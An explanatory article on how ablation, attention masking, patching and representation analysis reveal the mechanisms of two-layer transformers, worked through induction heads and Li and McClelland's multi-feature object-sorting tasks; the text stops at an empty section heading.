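# Ablation and representation analysis of two-layer transformers on multi-level tasks

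## Two-layer transformers, ablation and representation analysis

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items (words, digits, coloured shapes) by moving information between positions in the sequence. Large language models are transformers with dozens of layers and billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. To find out how such networks arrive at their answers, researchers often start with much smaller, two-layer transformers, trained on tasks whose rules the researchers wrote themselves. Many of these are multi-level tasks, in which the answer depends on an intermediate result. For example, the tens digit of 47 + 38 depends on the carry from the units column. Sorting objects by shape, and by colour within each shape, requires forming the groups before ordering the objects inside them.

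A two-layer transformer can learn tasks of this sort, but its accuracy alone reveals little about how it solves them. It might compute the carry and then use it, or it might have learned a shortcut that gives the same answers. Researchers have two main ways to investigate this. In ablation, they disable part of the trained network and measure how far its performance falls. In representation analysis, they examine the network's intermediate vectors to determine what they encode. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a trained network's computation from its weights and its activations (the values its parts produce for a given input).

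### Inside a two-layer transformer

The network receives its input as tokens, one for each item in the sequence. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and many designs add a second vector for the token's position. Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every later part of the network adds its output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all layers use to exchange information.

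Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which then applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at a position into scores called logits, one for each possible output token. The token with the highest score is the network's answer.

A single head works with four matrices, which training sets: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. The head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ at the position that is to receive information, and a key $W_K x_j$ at each position that could supply it. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

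$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right)$$

(Most implementations also divide the score by the square root of the key's length.) The output of the head at position $i$ is then a weighted sum over the source positions:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The formula splits the head into two parts, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK and OV circuits. The QK circuit ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) determines where information comes from, and the OV circuit ($W_V$ and $W_O$) determines what the head copies from there and in what form it arrives. With the attention weights fixed at their recorded values, the rest of the head is linear.

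Heads in the same layer read the same input vectors in parallel, so none can use another's output. To see how this limits a model, Elhage and colleagues studied language models with one layer and no MLPs. They showed that such a model amounts to a table of two-token statistics plus a collection of "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token and the present token together change the odds of the next one. A head stores these patterns in factored form, roughly $f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, which produces a characteristic error. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

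A second layer changes the situation because its heads start from the sum of the embeddings and everything that the first layer added. Call the first layer's contribution at position $j$ $a_j$, so that the second layer receives $x_j + a_j$, and abbreviate $W_Q^\top W_K$ as $M$. The attention score of a second-layer head then has four terms:

$$(x_i + a_i)^\top M (x_j + a_j) = x_i^\top M x_j + x_i^\top M a_j + a_i^\top M x_j + a_i^\top M a_j$$

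A one-layer network would have only the term $x_i^\top M x_j$. The term with $a_j$ alone lets a first-layer result affect which source positions receive attention. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the result enters through the key. The term with $a_i$ alone does the same through the query (Q-composition), and $a_i^\top M a_j$ combines the two. In V-composition, the first-layer result enters through the value, so the second head passes on information that the first has already moved.

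This is why two layers suit a task with two levels. In multi-digit addition, for example, a first-layer head could bring the two digits of a column together, the first MLP could compute whether their sum reaches ten, and a second-layer head at the next column could fetch the result. The architecture does not force this division of labour, though. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, most heads appeared to take no substantial part in composition and behaved like additional skip-trigram heads. Experimenters therefore have to establish whether a given network computes an intermediate result in its first layer and uses it in the second.

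### Ablation, masking and patching

To ablate a component, an experimenter runs the network as usual but overwrites the component's output before the rest of the network receives it. The component may be a head or an MLP, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, extend the list to single neurons, directions in activation space, token embeddings and whole layers. Let $m$ be some metric of performance, $a_c$ the output of component $c$, and $\tilde a$ the replacement. The ablation effect is the average difference in the metric over inputs $x$:

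$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,m(x) - m(x;\ a_c \leftarrow \tilde a)\,\right]$$

A positive $\Delta_c$ means that the ablation hurt performance if the metric is accuracy, but a negative one does if the metric is a loss, since lower loss is better. The choice of metric can change the result, because accuracy falls only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, while the loss or the gap between two logits also changes when the preference for the right answer weakens.

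The choice of $\tilde a$ matters at least as much. Zero ablation sets the component's output to the zero vector. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. As an invented example, suppose a head adds 5.1 along some direction of the residual stream when the next object is a cube and 4.9 when it is a sphere, both equally common, and the second layer has adapted to values near 5. Zero ablation removes both the information about shape and the constant 5. The second layer then receives a value unlike anything in its training, so some of the measured damage has nothing to do with shape. Mean ablation inserts 5.0, which removes the information about shape but keeps the constant. Resample ablation inserts 5.1 or 4.9 at random, so the second layer receives the value for the wrong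 shape half the time.

Mean ablation also has a weakness, because it can insert a vector that no input produces. If a component's outputs lie on a circle, for example, their mean is the centre. Resampling always yields a realistic vector, but it inserts misleading information when the experimenter only wanted to remove information. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that hurts performance least. Zero and the mean are also constants, so on the same data optimal ablation never gives a higher estimate of the component's importance than they do.

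A head may draw on several positions for different purposes, and ablating the whole head removes all of them at once. Masking removes only some attention weights, such as those from a tens digit back to the units column. If the mask is applied before the softmax, the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. If it is applied afterwards, the head's output shrinks, so the two kinds of masking can give different results.

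Patching traces where a particular piece of information travels in the model. The experimenter picks two inputs that differ in one respect, say 41 + 38, which has no carry from the units, and 47 + 38, which has one. The experimenter then inserts the output that one head produced on 47 + 38 into the run on 41 + 38. If the answer changes from 79 to 89, that head's output conveys the carry. The operation is the same as in resample ablation, but here the experimenter measures whether the model's output follows the inserted activation rather than how much performance drops. Path patching restricts the insertion to one route, so that, for example, only one second-layer head receives the altered signal while all other parts still get the original.

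A component is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour under the stated ablation, and a set of components is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the set is ablated. Neither property implies the other. If two heads supply the same information, either can be removed without harm, so neither is necessary. Networks can also contain backup components, which take over only when another part fails. Conversely, the head in the invented example could be necessary under zero ablation merely because it supplies the constant 5. A claim that a head is necessary is therefore incomplete without the ablation, the metric and the inputs.

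### Examining the vectors

Ablation shows what depends on a component, while representation analysis examines what the component's output contains. Single coordinates of the residual stream are a poor place to begin this analysis because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, and all the matrices that interact with it to match, without changing the network's behaviour. Any informative description must still hold after such a rotation, and the three standard tools all give descriptions that do.

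Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two or three directions often makes structure visible, such as separate clusters for cubes and spheres. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, mention that Elman applied PCA in 1991 to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to track how they changed as the network read a sentence word by word. PCA ranks directions by variance, which doesn't measure how much the network uses them. A feature that determines the answer may vary too little to appear in the plot, while the direction of greatest variation may reflect something that no later component responds to.

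A similarity matrix avoids the choice of axes. The researcher computes the similarity of every pair of vectors, commonly the cosine of the angle between them,

$$s_{pq} = \frac{x_p \cdot x_q}{\lVert x_p\rVert\,\lVert x_q\rVert}$$

and arranges the values in a grid. If the inputs are in order of shape and bright blocks appear along the diagonal, vectors for the same shape point in similar directions. When the blocks are absent in the first layer and present in the second, grouping has emerged in between. But cosine similarity pools all directions, so a large component that all vectors share can hide the small differences that matter, and the grid does not indicate which direction carries the grouping.

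A linear probe is a simple classifier that the researcher trains to predict a feature, such as "this column produces a carry", from the network's internal vectors. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and tests the probe on unseen inputs. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the vector's entries can recover the feature, so a later layer, which also begins with weighted sums, could in principle recover it too. If accuracy is low, the feature may still be present in a form that no linear classifier can extract. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that high accuracy does not show that the network uses the feature; networks can contain decodable features that play no part in the answer.

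### A worked example: the induction head

The best-known mechanism in two-layer transformers completes repetitions. If A was followed by B earlier in a sequence and A appears again, the network predicts B. For example, the tokenizer may split "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a story has already mentioned the name and the text reaches "urs" again, "ley" is a good prediction. The task is modestly multi-level because the network must first locate the right token, using the token just before it, and then copy it.

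Elhage and colleagues found that two heads in sequence accomplish this. At every position, a "previous-token head" in the first layer attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at B then encodes both its own token, B, and the preceding token, A, in different subspaces. The second-layer head, called the induction head, takes its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head filled, so the key at B encodes A. At the later A, the induction head's query also encodes A, so it matches that key and the head attends to B. The OV circuit then copies B into the residual stream at the current position in a form that raises B's logit. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

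If induction heads match and copy tokens in general, rather than relying on which words tend to follow which, they should also work on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues saw the expected attention patterns on random sequences repeated three times. They also looked for matching and copying in the weights. A matrix that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues, because a positive eigenvalue marks a group of tokens that raise their own scores, whereas a random matrix has equal numbers of positive and negative ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads, and all the induction heads in the two-layer model were at the positive extreme for both copying (OV) and matching (QK). The test is not fully independent, because the researchers had selected these heads by the size of their K-composition, but large K-composition need not be positive. They add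 that a matrix with positive eigenvalues copies only "on average" and may still lower the score of some tokens.

Ablating either head should make the prediction fail, although the two heads do different jobs. Without the induction head, nothing copies B, and the network has to fall back on cruder statistics. Without the previous-token head, the induction head's keys no longer contain the preceding token, so on the simple account it finds no match and attends to the start token. Freezing the attention weights separates the two roles. If the experimenter records the weights in a normal run and forces them on the network while the previous-token head is off, the induction head still attends to B and copies it, because B's identity comes from B's own embedding. The previous-token head therefore contributes by determining where the induction head attends.

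### Measuring separate paths

Elhage and colleagues also used the frozen-weights trick to measure more systematically how much each kind of path through the model lowers the loss. With the attention weights fixed, a two-layer attention-only model is a sum of paths from input to output: the direct path from embedding to unembedding, paths through one head, and paths through a head in each layer. The last kind corresponds to V-composition, and they call such pairs of heads virtual attention heads. They isolated each kind of path by running the model several times.

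In the first run they record all attention weights. In the second they impose those weights and save every head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead, so the loss reflects only the direct path. In the third they impose the weights again, add the outputs saved in the second run, and save the new outputs. Since the added outputs were computed from the embeddings alone, the loss now reflects the direct path and all single-head paths. A fourth run adds the outputs saved in the third, which brings in the two-head paths and so includes every path in the model. The difference in loss between successive runs is the marginal effect of the paths added.

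The virtual heads had a small marginal effect. Most of the gain came from the simpler paths, and when Elhage and colleagues divided the single-head paths by layer, the second layer appeared more important. This comparison understates the role of first-layer heads, because the frozen attention weights already contain everything the first layer contributed through queries and keys, including all the work of the previous-token head, and the procedure credits that work to the second layer. The researchers note that the result rules out V-composition as important in this model but has no bearing on Q- or K-composition.

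For those they turned to the weights and computed how strongly each second-layer head draws on the output of each first-layer head, as the norm of a product of matrices,

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

for K-composition, less the value typical of random matrices. The published diagram showed a strikingly simple picture, with K-composition between a single first-layer head and some second-layer heads, and nothing else. Part of that simplicity was a bug. The software had reordered the matrices in a way that is valid for eigenvalues but not for this norm, and the faulty quantity responded very strongly to exactly the pattern that induction heads produce while filtering out the rest. In the corrected diagram the previous-token head keeps its importance, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends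 to the last several tokens.

A later experiment put a number on how much the simple account leaves out. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a mechanism by resampling everything that the hypothesis declares irrelevant; a correct hypothesis should leave performance where it was. The experimenters restricted the test to tokens after which induction tends to help. Resample ablation of the two induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so these heads plainly matter. The experimenters then gave the induction heads genuine input only along the routes named in the textbook account (the embedding for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys) and random input along all others. This recovered 35% of the 0.053 gap.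 They went on to admit further routes, with these results:

| Genuine input available to the induction heads | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus four first-layer heads in full, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
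| As in the third row, with three of those heads simplified, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In each of the first three columns, the experimenters restricted one input of the induction heads and left the other two intact. In the last column, they restricted all three. The joint figure is always close to the product of the separate ones (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36), roughly as expected if each restriction removed part of the signal independently. The textbook account was weakest on the query. Three first-layer heads attend mainly to copies of the current token, wherever they occur, and add a transformed version of that token to the residual stream, which the induction heads also depend on. The last row treats these heads as if each attended only to its own position. It recovers a little less than the row above it, but it is the better explanation because it specifies what the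 heads do instead of running them unchanged.

### Earlier disputes, and three kinds of claim

Both lines of work have a prehistory in the study of larger language models. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, reported that one can remove a large percentage of the heads in trained translation models and in BERT, a language model of the time, without much effect on performance. Voita and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about translation models in the same year, and found that the heads worth keeping tended to have recognisable roles. Removing heads one at a time is slow in a large network, and a score in the spirit of Michel and colleagues remains in use as a substitute. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) defines it as

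$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\,\right|$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. This is the size of the change in loss that a straight-line extrapolation predicts for zero ablation. Where the network is far from linear the extrapolation can fail, and the induction circuit is a case in point. Elhage and colleagues note that when an induction head attends to one position with near certainty, its softmax is saturated and the gradient on the keys is tiny. A gradient score could then rate the previous-token head as unimportant although the whole mechanism rests on it.

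Another debate in 2019 was about attention weights, which many researchers had been reading as explanations, taking the words a network attended to as the reasons for its output. In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace argued against this reading because, in the text classifiers they studied, one could often substitute very different attention weights and get nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in "Attention is not not Explanation" that a trained model produces these weights, so they aren't free to vary on their own, and that whether attention counts as explanation depends on what one requires of an explanation. Induction heads provide some support for both positions. An induction head's attention pattern is a good guide to what it will predict, but the pattern of the previous-token head, taken alone, shows only that it attends to the preceding token, not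 that another head depends on it to find its target.

Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from conflating three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a component matters. An ablation can establish this for a given replacement, metric and set of inputs. The rise in loss from 0.160 to 0.213 establishes it for the two induction heads, whatever method those heads used. The second is that a feature is encoded. A probe that recovered "the previous token was A" from the vector at B would establish this, even if no second-layer head used that subspace. The third, and most demanding, is that the network runs a given algorithm. An algorithm specifies which information goes where and what happens to it, so this claim predicts the results of interventions nobody has tried yet, and it can be partly right. The textbook account of induction correctly identifies the previous-token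 head, the match and the copy, but as a full description of one small model it recovered only 35% of the effect it was meant to explain.

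## Sorting and grouping objects by several features

In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) gave small transformers harder tasks than completing a repetition, which takes only two short steps. In these tasks, the network receives a list of objects and returns them in a different order. The researchers searched for the smallest network that could do this reliably, then used attention maps, ablation and PCA to study its solution. They also presented the work at a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on attention and expanded it into a journal paper, *Representations and Computations in Transformers That Support Generalization on Structured Tasks* (2023).

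### Objects, tasks and labels

Each object has one of five shapes, one of five colours and one of five textures, so there are 125 possible objects. The values of each feature have a fixed order. For example, circles come before squares, which come before pentagons, and red comes before purple, which comes before blue. The input doesn't specify these orders, so the network has to learn them from correct training examples.

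As an invented example, take a list of five objects, each with a number attached: a blue striped square (4), a purple dotted circle (11), a red plain square (19), a purple plain circle (30) and a red striped pentagon (42). Suppose that plain comes before striped and striped before dotted. To sort the list by shape, then colour, then texture, one starts with the circles. Both are purple, so texture decides, and the plain circle (30) precedes the dotted one (11). Of the two squares, the red one (19) precedes the blue one (4), and the pentagon (42) comes last. The same list gives a different answer in each of the six tasks:

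| Task | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Keep the input order | 4, 11, 19, 30, 42 |
| Reverse | Invert the input order | 42, 30, 19, 11, 4 |
| Group by shape | Order the shapes, keep the input order within each | 11, 30, 4, 19, 42 |
| Group by colour | Order the colours, keep the input order within each | 19, 42, 11, 30, 4 |
| Sort by shape | Shape, then colour, then texture | 30, 11, 19, 4, 42 |
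| Sort by colour | Colour, then shape, then texture | 19, 42, 30, 11, 4 |

Copying and reversing have a single level. In the other four tasks, an object's place depends first on its group and then on its rank within the group.

The attached numbers replace the usual encoding of position. If a network trains only on lists of up to 25 objects, longer lists contain position vectors that did not appear in training. Li and McClelland instead drew random whole numbers from 0 to 49, put them in ascending order and gave one to each object as a label. A list of five objects can therefore contain label 42, and every label appears in training even though long lists do not. A list of 50 objects uses all the labels. The labels show which of two objects came first but not how many lie between them. The range limits lists to 50 objects, because longer ones would need labels that did not appear in training,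 but an experimenter can choose a larger range at the start.

Li and McClelland generated 100,000 lists of 5 to 50 objects. They trained the networks on the roughly 46,000 lists with 5 to 25 objects and tested length generalization on the roughly 54,000 with 26 to 50. An end-of-sequence (EOS) token follows each list and is the starting point for the first output. For every later output, the network starts from the previous object and predicts the features and label of the next one. During training, they always supplied the correct previous object, whatever the network had predicted (teacher forcing). They tested the networks both under teacher forcing and in free generation, where the network continues from its own answers.

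Item accuracy gives partial credit, so a prediction with two of the three features right scores two thirds. Blind guessing would score about 20% on this measure. Label accuracy gives no partial credit.

### One layer against two

Li and McClelland first trained separate networks for single tasks. They write [1] or [2] for a single layer with one or two heads, and [1,1] for two layers with one head each. The one-layer networks had wider vectors (184 dimensions against 128) to keep the total number of weights about equal. The averages over four seeds on the longer lists were as follows:

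| Task | Heads | Order encoding | Item accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | [1] | Random labels | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse | [1] | Random labels | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Sort by shape | [1] | Random labels | 76.5% | 51.8% |
| Sort by shape | [2] | Random labels | 91.0% | 78.0% |
| Sort by shape | [1,1] | Random labels | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Group by shape | [1,1] | Random labels | 98.4% | 99.3% |
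| Sort by shape | [1,1] | Sinusoidal positions | 57.0% | 16.5% |
| Sort by shape | [1,1] | Learned positions | 73.2% | 40.5% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because, for each seed, Li and McClelland chose the training checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the longer lists. Small error rates also add up over a list. If errors were independent, a label accuracy of 98.4% would leave only about 45% of 50-object lists with every label correct. The share of perfect lists fell with length, but the two-layer networks still scored very well when Li and McClelland allowed errors in up to 5% of the tokens.

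The last two rows of the table show how much the labels matter. Networks with position encodings also did worse on lists of the lengths used in training. Li and McClelland suggest that, for learned encodings, this is because later positions appeared too rarely in training. Longer lists add another difficulty because the network has to output each object's position. About a third of the objects in the test lists are beyond position 25, and those positions were never correct answers in training. The comparison therefore tests length generalization in this task format and is weaker evidence about position encodings in general.

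With labels, the one-layer networks could exploit some regularities at the ends of the list. For instance, the object with the lowest value on all three features always comes first if it is present, and the one with the highest values comes last. But the networks failed to sort the objects in the middle. Li and McClelland suspect that a single layer is overloaded if it has to both relate the objects to each other and read out the right one.

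A short calculation, which is not in their paper, makes the difficulty more precise. The network receives each object as the sum of a vector for its shape, one for its colour, one for its texture and one for its label. In the first layer, the attention score of a candidate object for a given query is then also a sum:

$$\mathrm{score} = \alpha(\text{shape}) + \beta(\text{colour}) + \gamma(\text{texture}) + \lambda(\text{label})$$

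The four functions can change with the query, but not with the other objects in the list. Suppose the network has just returned a purple circle. In one list, the other objects are a red circle and a blue circle. The red circle has already appeared in the output, so the head should score the blue circle higher. In a second list, the purple circle is the only circle, and a red square and a blue square remain. Here the head should score the red square higher. If the red objects have the same texture and label in both lists, and so do the blue ones, then the difference between the red and blue scores is the same in both lists. That difference would need to be positive for one list and negative for the other, so no choice of weights can satisfy both.

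Grouping leads to the same conflict, with labels in place of colours. Copying doesn't, because the head only has to find the next higher label, which the function $\lambda$ can express for every query. Reversing works the same way with the next lower label. The calculation separates the tasks that a single one-headed layer learned from the one on which it failed. It is also consistent with the result in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), where a one-layer, attention-only network learns to sort lists of plain numbers. A number has only one feature to rank, so one function of the candidate is enough.

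This argument shows only that a single first-layer head cannot always point to the right object. A network could still attend to a blend of several objects, and the MLP could compute the answer from that blend. Two heads could also divide the task, with one attending to the next object within the group and the other to the start of the next group. That would be consistent with the rise from 76.5% to 91.0%, though the published analyses don't establish it. For sorting, the conflict also depends on the input format. If each of the 125 items had its own unrelated vector, a score could in principle reflect any ranking of the items, so the number of levels in a task depends partly on how the experimenter presents it.

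A second layer could overcome this limitation in at least two ways. The first-layer head could add information about the rest of the group, such as whether any circles remain, to the current object's representation. Alternatively, the first MLP could turn the sum of features into combinations, such as "red circle", without information from other objects. The accuracy table cannot show which of these happens, because the [1,1] network has both an additional attention step and an additional MLP before its final choice.

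### Attention within the shape group

The attention maps support the first possibility for the single-task sorting network. When the current object is a circle, the first-layer head attends mostly to the unsorted circles. The second-layer head then attends almost exclusively to the object that should come next, and the network reads the features and label from that object. Li and McClelland found this pattern across sequences and seeds, and a similar one in networks that group by shape. One-layer networks gave some attention to upcoming objects but showed no consistent structure across shape groups.

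A head that spreads its attention over several circles adds a weighted average of their value vectors to the current position. The second layer's query can then reflect both the current object and the rest of its group, which is the kind of information missing from the example with the two lists. This would be Q-composition in the terms of Elhage and colleagues, with the information about the rest of the group as the intermediate result.

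Li and McClelland also found that the first-layer head gave more attention to the EOS token towards the end of each shape group, by a similar amount in early and late groups. Since the list doesn't end after the circles, they take this as a sign that the network processes each group in the same systematic way. The extra attention could signal that the group is nearly exhausted. It could also be a by-product of the softmax, because the attention weights must sum to one even when few relevant objects are left, as happens when an induction head finds no match.

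In the preprint, the only evidence for this account of the single-task network is attention maps, since the ablations were done on the six-task networks. The maps don't show what the head copies or whether the second layer needs it. If the account is right, masking the first-layer head's attention to the shape group should hurt performance most at the last object of each group, where the network has to move on to the next shape. The same mask should hurt performance little at any position if the first MLP does the essential computation.

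### Order in the embeddings

To sort correctly, the network must have stored the order of the shapes, colours and textures somewhere. Li and McClelland looked for this order in the 15 embedding vectors, one for each feature value, by taking the dot product of every pair. Vectors for different features were mostly orthogonal. For shape and colour, values close together in the sort order had more similar vectors than values far apart.

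The structure was weaker for texture, and the texture vectors were smaller. Li and McClelland attribute this to texture's smaller role as the third sorting criterion. Texture matters only between objects that share both shape and colour, and a rough count supports their explanation by showing that few do. In a training list of average length (15 objects), an object shares its shape with 2.8 others on average, but both shape and colour with only 0.56.

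They also tracked how the order emerged during training by comparing the embeddings with an idealised ordered code. In this code each value is a Gaussian bump centred on its rank, so neighbouring values overlap and distant ones hardly do. If $e_k$ is the embedding of the $k$-th value of a feature and $g_k(\sigma)$ the corresponding bump with spread $\sigma$, they looked in essence for the spread that minimises

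$$\frac{1}{25}\sum_{k,l}\left(e_k\cdot e_l - g_k(\sigma)\cdot g_l(\sigma)\right)^2$$

Early in training, all three features began to acquire their order at the same time. Later, the colour embeddings came to match the idealised code better and faster, while the shape embeddings moved away from it. Shape, the most important sorting criterion, therefore ended up with a less regular code than colour. This may be because the first-layer head mainly has to determine whether two objects have the same shape, and distinct vectors are more useful for that than graded ones. The similarity analysis cannot confirm this explanation.

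This is evidence about what the embeddings encode. To test whether the network uses these similarities to sort, an experimenter could swap the embeddings of two colours, such as red and blue, and check whether the output places blue objects before red ones. The swap would also change what the network reads out as an object's colour, so the labels would be a better record of the order.

### Six tasks in one network

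Li and McClelland then trained networks on all six tasks together. A task token at the start of the input specified the task, and the training lists were otherwise the same. The [1,1] network was no longer adequate, with an average item accuracy of 83.4% and wide variation between seeds. More heads helped, but it mattered where they were. The table gives item accuracy on the longer lists, averaged over all tasks, with the standard deviation over four seeds:

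| Heads in the larger layer ($n$) | Early: [$n$,1] | Late: [1,$n$] | Both layers: [$n$,$n$] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.5 ± 17.7 | 96.1 ± 0.2 | 97.0 ± 0.9 |
| 3 | 68.1 ± 19.3 | 98.7 ± 0.8 | 98.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 ± 22.2 | 99.4 ± 0.3 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| 6 | 97.8 ± 0.2 | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 99.1 ± 0.3 |

Networks with four heads in the first layer and one in the second ([4,1]) averaged 77.9%. The reverse arrangement ([1,4]) averaged 99.4%, slightly more than four heads in both layers. However, the [4,1] results had a standard deviation of 22 points over four seeds. Some of these networks did far better than others, so the average doesn't represent a typical one. [6,1] reached 97.8% with almost no variation, which shows that one head in the second layer can be enough. The position of the heads seems to affect how reliably training finds a good solution more than whether one exists.

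In copying, the [4,1] networks returned the right label 98.5% of the time, but their item accuracy was only 72.0%. This suggests that when they failed, they had usually located the next object but did not carry over its features. In the two sorting tasks, label accuracy was lower (76.7% and 71.3%) than item accuracy (84.0% and 82.5%).

Li and McClelland suggest that a narrow first layer suits this set of tasks because several of them share a grouping feature. Another reason may be that an object's embedding contains its features and label but nothing about the task, so the first layer's attention scores between objects are identical in all six tasks. For example, a first-layer head that attends to objects of the same shape also does so when the task is to sort by colour. Attention between objects can depend on the task only after the first layer has brought information from the task token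 to the other positions, so additional heads are more useful in the second layer.

### Removing whole heads

For the ablations, Li and McClelland focused on their best network, one of the [1,4] models. In the first experiment, they zero-ablated one head at a time by setting all its attention weights to zero after the softmax.

No head was specific to one task, and most contributed to several. Disabling a head affected items and labels about equally. In all four multi-level tasks, one second-layer head attended to the first object of the next group, whether the groups were shapes or colours, and accuracy fell when Li and McClelland disabled it. The attention map suggests what this head does, and the ablation confirms that it matters, both under teacher forcing and in free generation. Such a head would also help with the conflict described earlier, because the best object in the next group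 and the best one in the current group need different scores. Measuring how much of the drop in accuracy occurred at the boundaries between groups would be a sharper test. Five groups have only four boundaries, so if the head matters only there, disabling it should affect few of the objects in a long list.

A different head appeared redundant under teacher forcing, where disabling it had little effect on any task, but disabling it significantly improved accuracy in free generation. The results can differ because teacher forcing gives the network the correct previous object at each step, so a mistake affects only one object. In free generation, the network continues from its own output, so if it skips an object, everything after it may be out of place.

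A barely visible change under teacher forcing can therefore become a large one in free generation. The test lists contain 38 objects on average. If errors are independent, an accuracy of 99.0% per object gives a 68% chance of reaching the end without a mistake, and 99.5% gives 83%. So the redundant head may have only added a little noise. It may instead have used the objects already returned. These were always correct in training, so nothing in training pushed the network to become robust to errors in them, and a head that relies on them would carry the network's earlier mistakes into later predictions. Li and McClelland don't determine which explanation is right. The six-task networks also predicted the EOS token less well when generating freely, although they predicted it perfectly under teacher forcing. Additional heads had made little difference to the learning curves but helped much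 more in free generation.

### Restricting attention to chosen tokens

The second experiment left all heads in place but let them read only from certain tokens. If $S_i$ is the set of permitted positions for the query at position $i$, the output of a head becomes

$$\tilde h_i = \sum_{j\in S_i} A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

Li and McClelland again removed weights after the softmax, so a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to the task token and 0.4 to other objects still adds only 0.6 times the task token's value vector when the other objects are masked. The network then adds the head's output to the residual stream and applies layer normalisation to the sum. The smaller the head's output, the larger the share of the sum that comes from the current object's own vector. A fall in accuracy could therefore be due to this shift in proportions as well as to missing information. Preserved accuracy is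 easier to interpret, because it shows that neither change did much harm.

The six-task network largely kept its accuracy on the grouping and sorting tasks when its first layer could read only from the task token and its second only from the object that should come next. The single-task network had apparently used its first layer to gather information about the rest of the group. The six-task network did not need that information as long as each object received the task.

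This contrast follows from how the network receives the task. A network that only sorts by shape can have that rule built into its weights, so its first-layer head can attend to other objects. A six-task network must first bring the task to each position, and the [1,4] model has only one head to do this. Attending to other circles would leave that head less attention for the task token, and would not help in the two colour tasks. In their workshop version, Li and McClelland describe both arrangements: the first layer contextualises objects using the task token or other objects in the group, and the second layer does more of the within-group or task-specific processing.

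If the first layer reads only from the task token, as the ablation suggests, each object's vector after that layer depends only on the object and the task. The network cannot yet have compared any two objects, so it has not grouped them as a person would by putting the circles in one pile. The first layer can, however, recode each object for the task so that one round of comparison in the second layer finds the next object. For the multi-level tasks, the intermediate result would then be a separate new description of each object. The first MLP probably does this recoding, because adding the same task vector to every object cannot by itself bring out shape in one task and colour in another. The evidence for the MLP's role is indirect, however, because the ablations in the preprint concern attention.

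The second-layer half of the condition also has a weakness. The mask allowed attention only to the correct next object, so attention to wrong objects could no longer affect the output. Masking before the softmax would have shown almost nothing about whether the network could find the correct object, because all attention would have moved there regardless. Masking after the softmax is a more demanding test because it keeps the weight that the network computed for that object. If the second layer had failed to find the object, this weight would have been too small to determine the output. But a head that divided its attention between the correct object and a wrong one would still appear more accurate under the mask than it was. Restricting only the first layer would avoid this problem.

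This result can be reconciled with the finding about the head that looks ahead to the next group if that head is useful mainly at the end of a group and silencing it elsewhere does little harm. In the middle of a group, the first object of the next group is not the next output, so the mask removes most of the head's attention, yet accuracy held up. At the end of a group, the first object of the next group is the next output, so the mask leaves the head's attention to it intact.

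The detailed analysis above covers one network, the best of those that Li and McClelland trained. An appendix has corresponding ablation and representation plots for other high-scoring networks, including ones with [1,4], [1,6], [4,4] and [6,6] architectures. Choosing only high-scoring networks could still favour one kind of solution, and transformers that differ only in their random seed can learn different sorting algorithms.

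### Task similarities, clusters and rings

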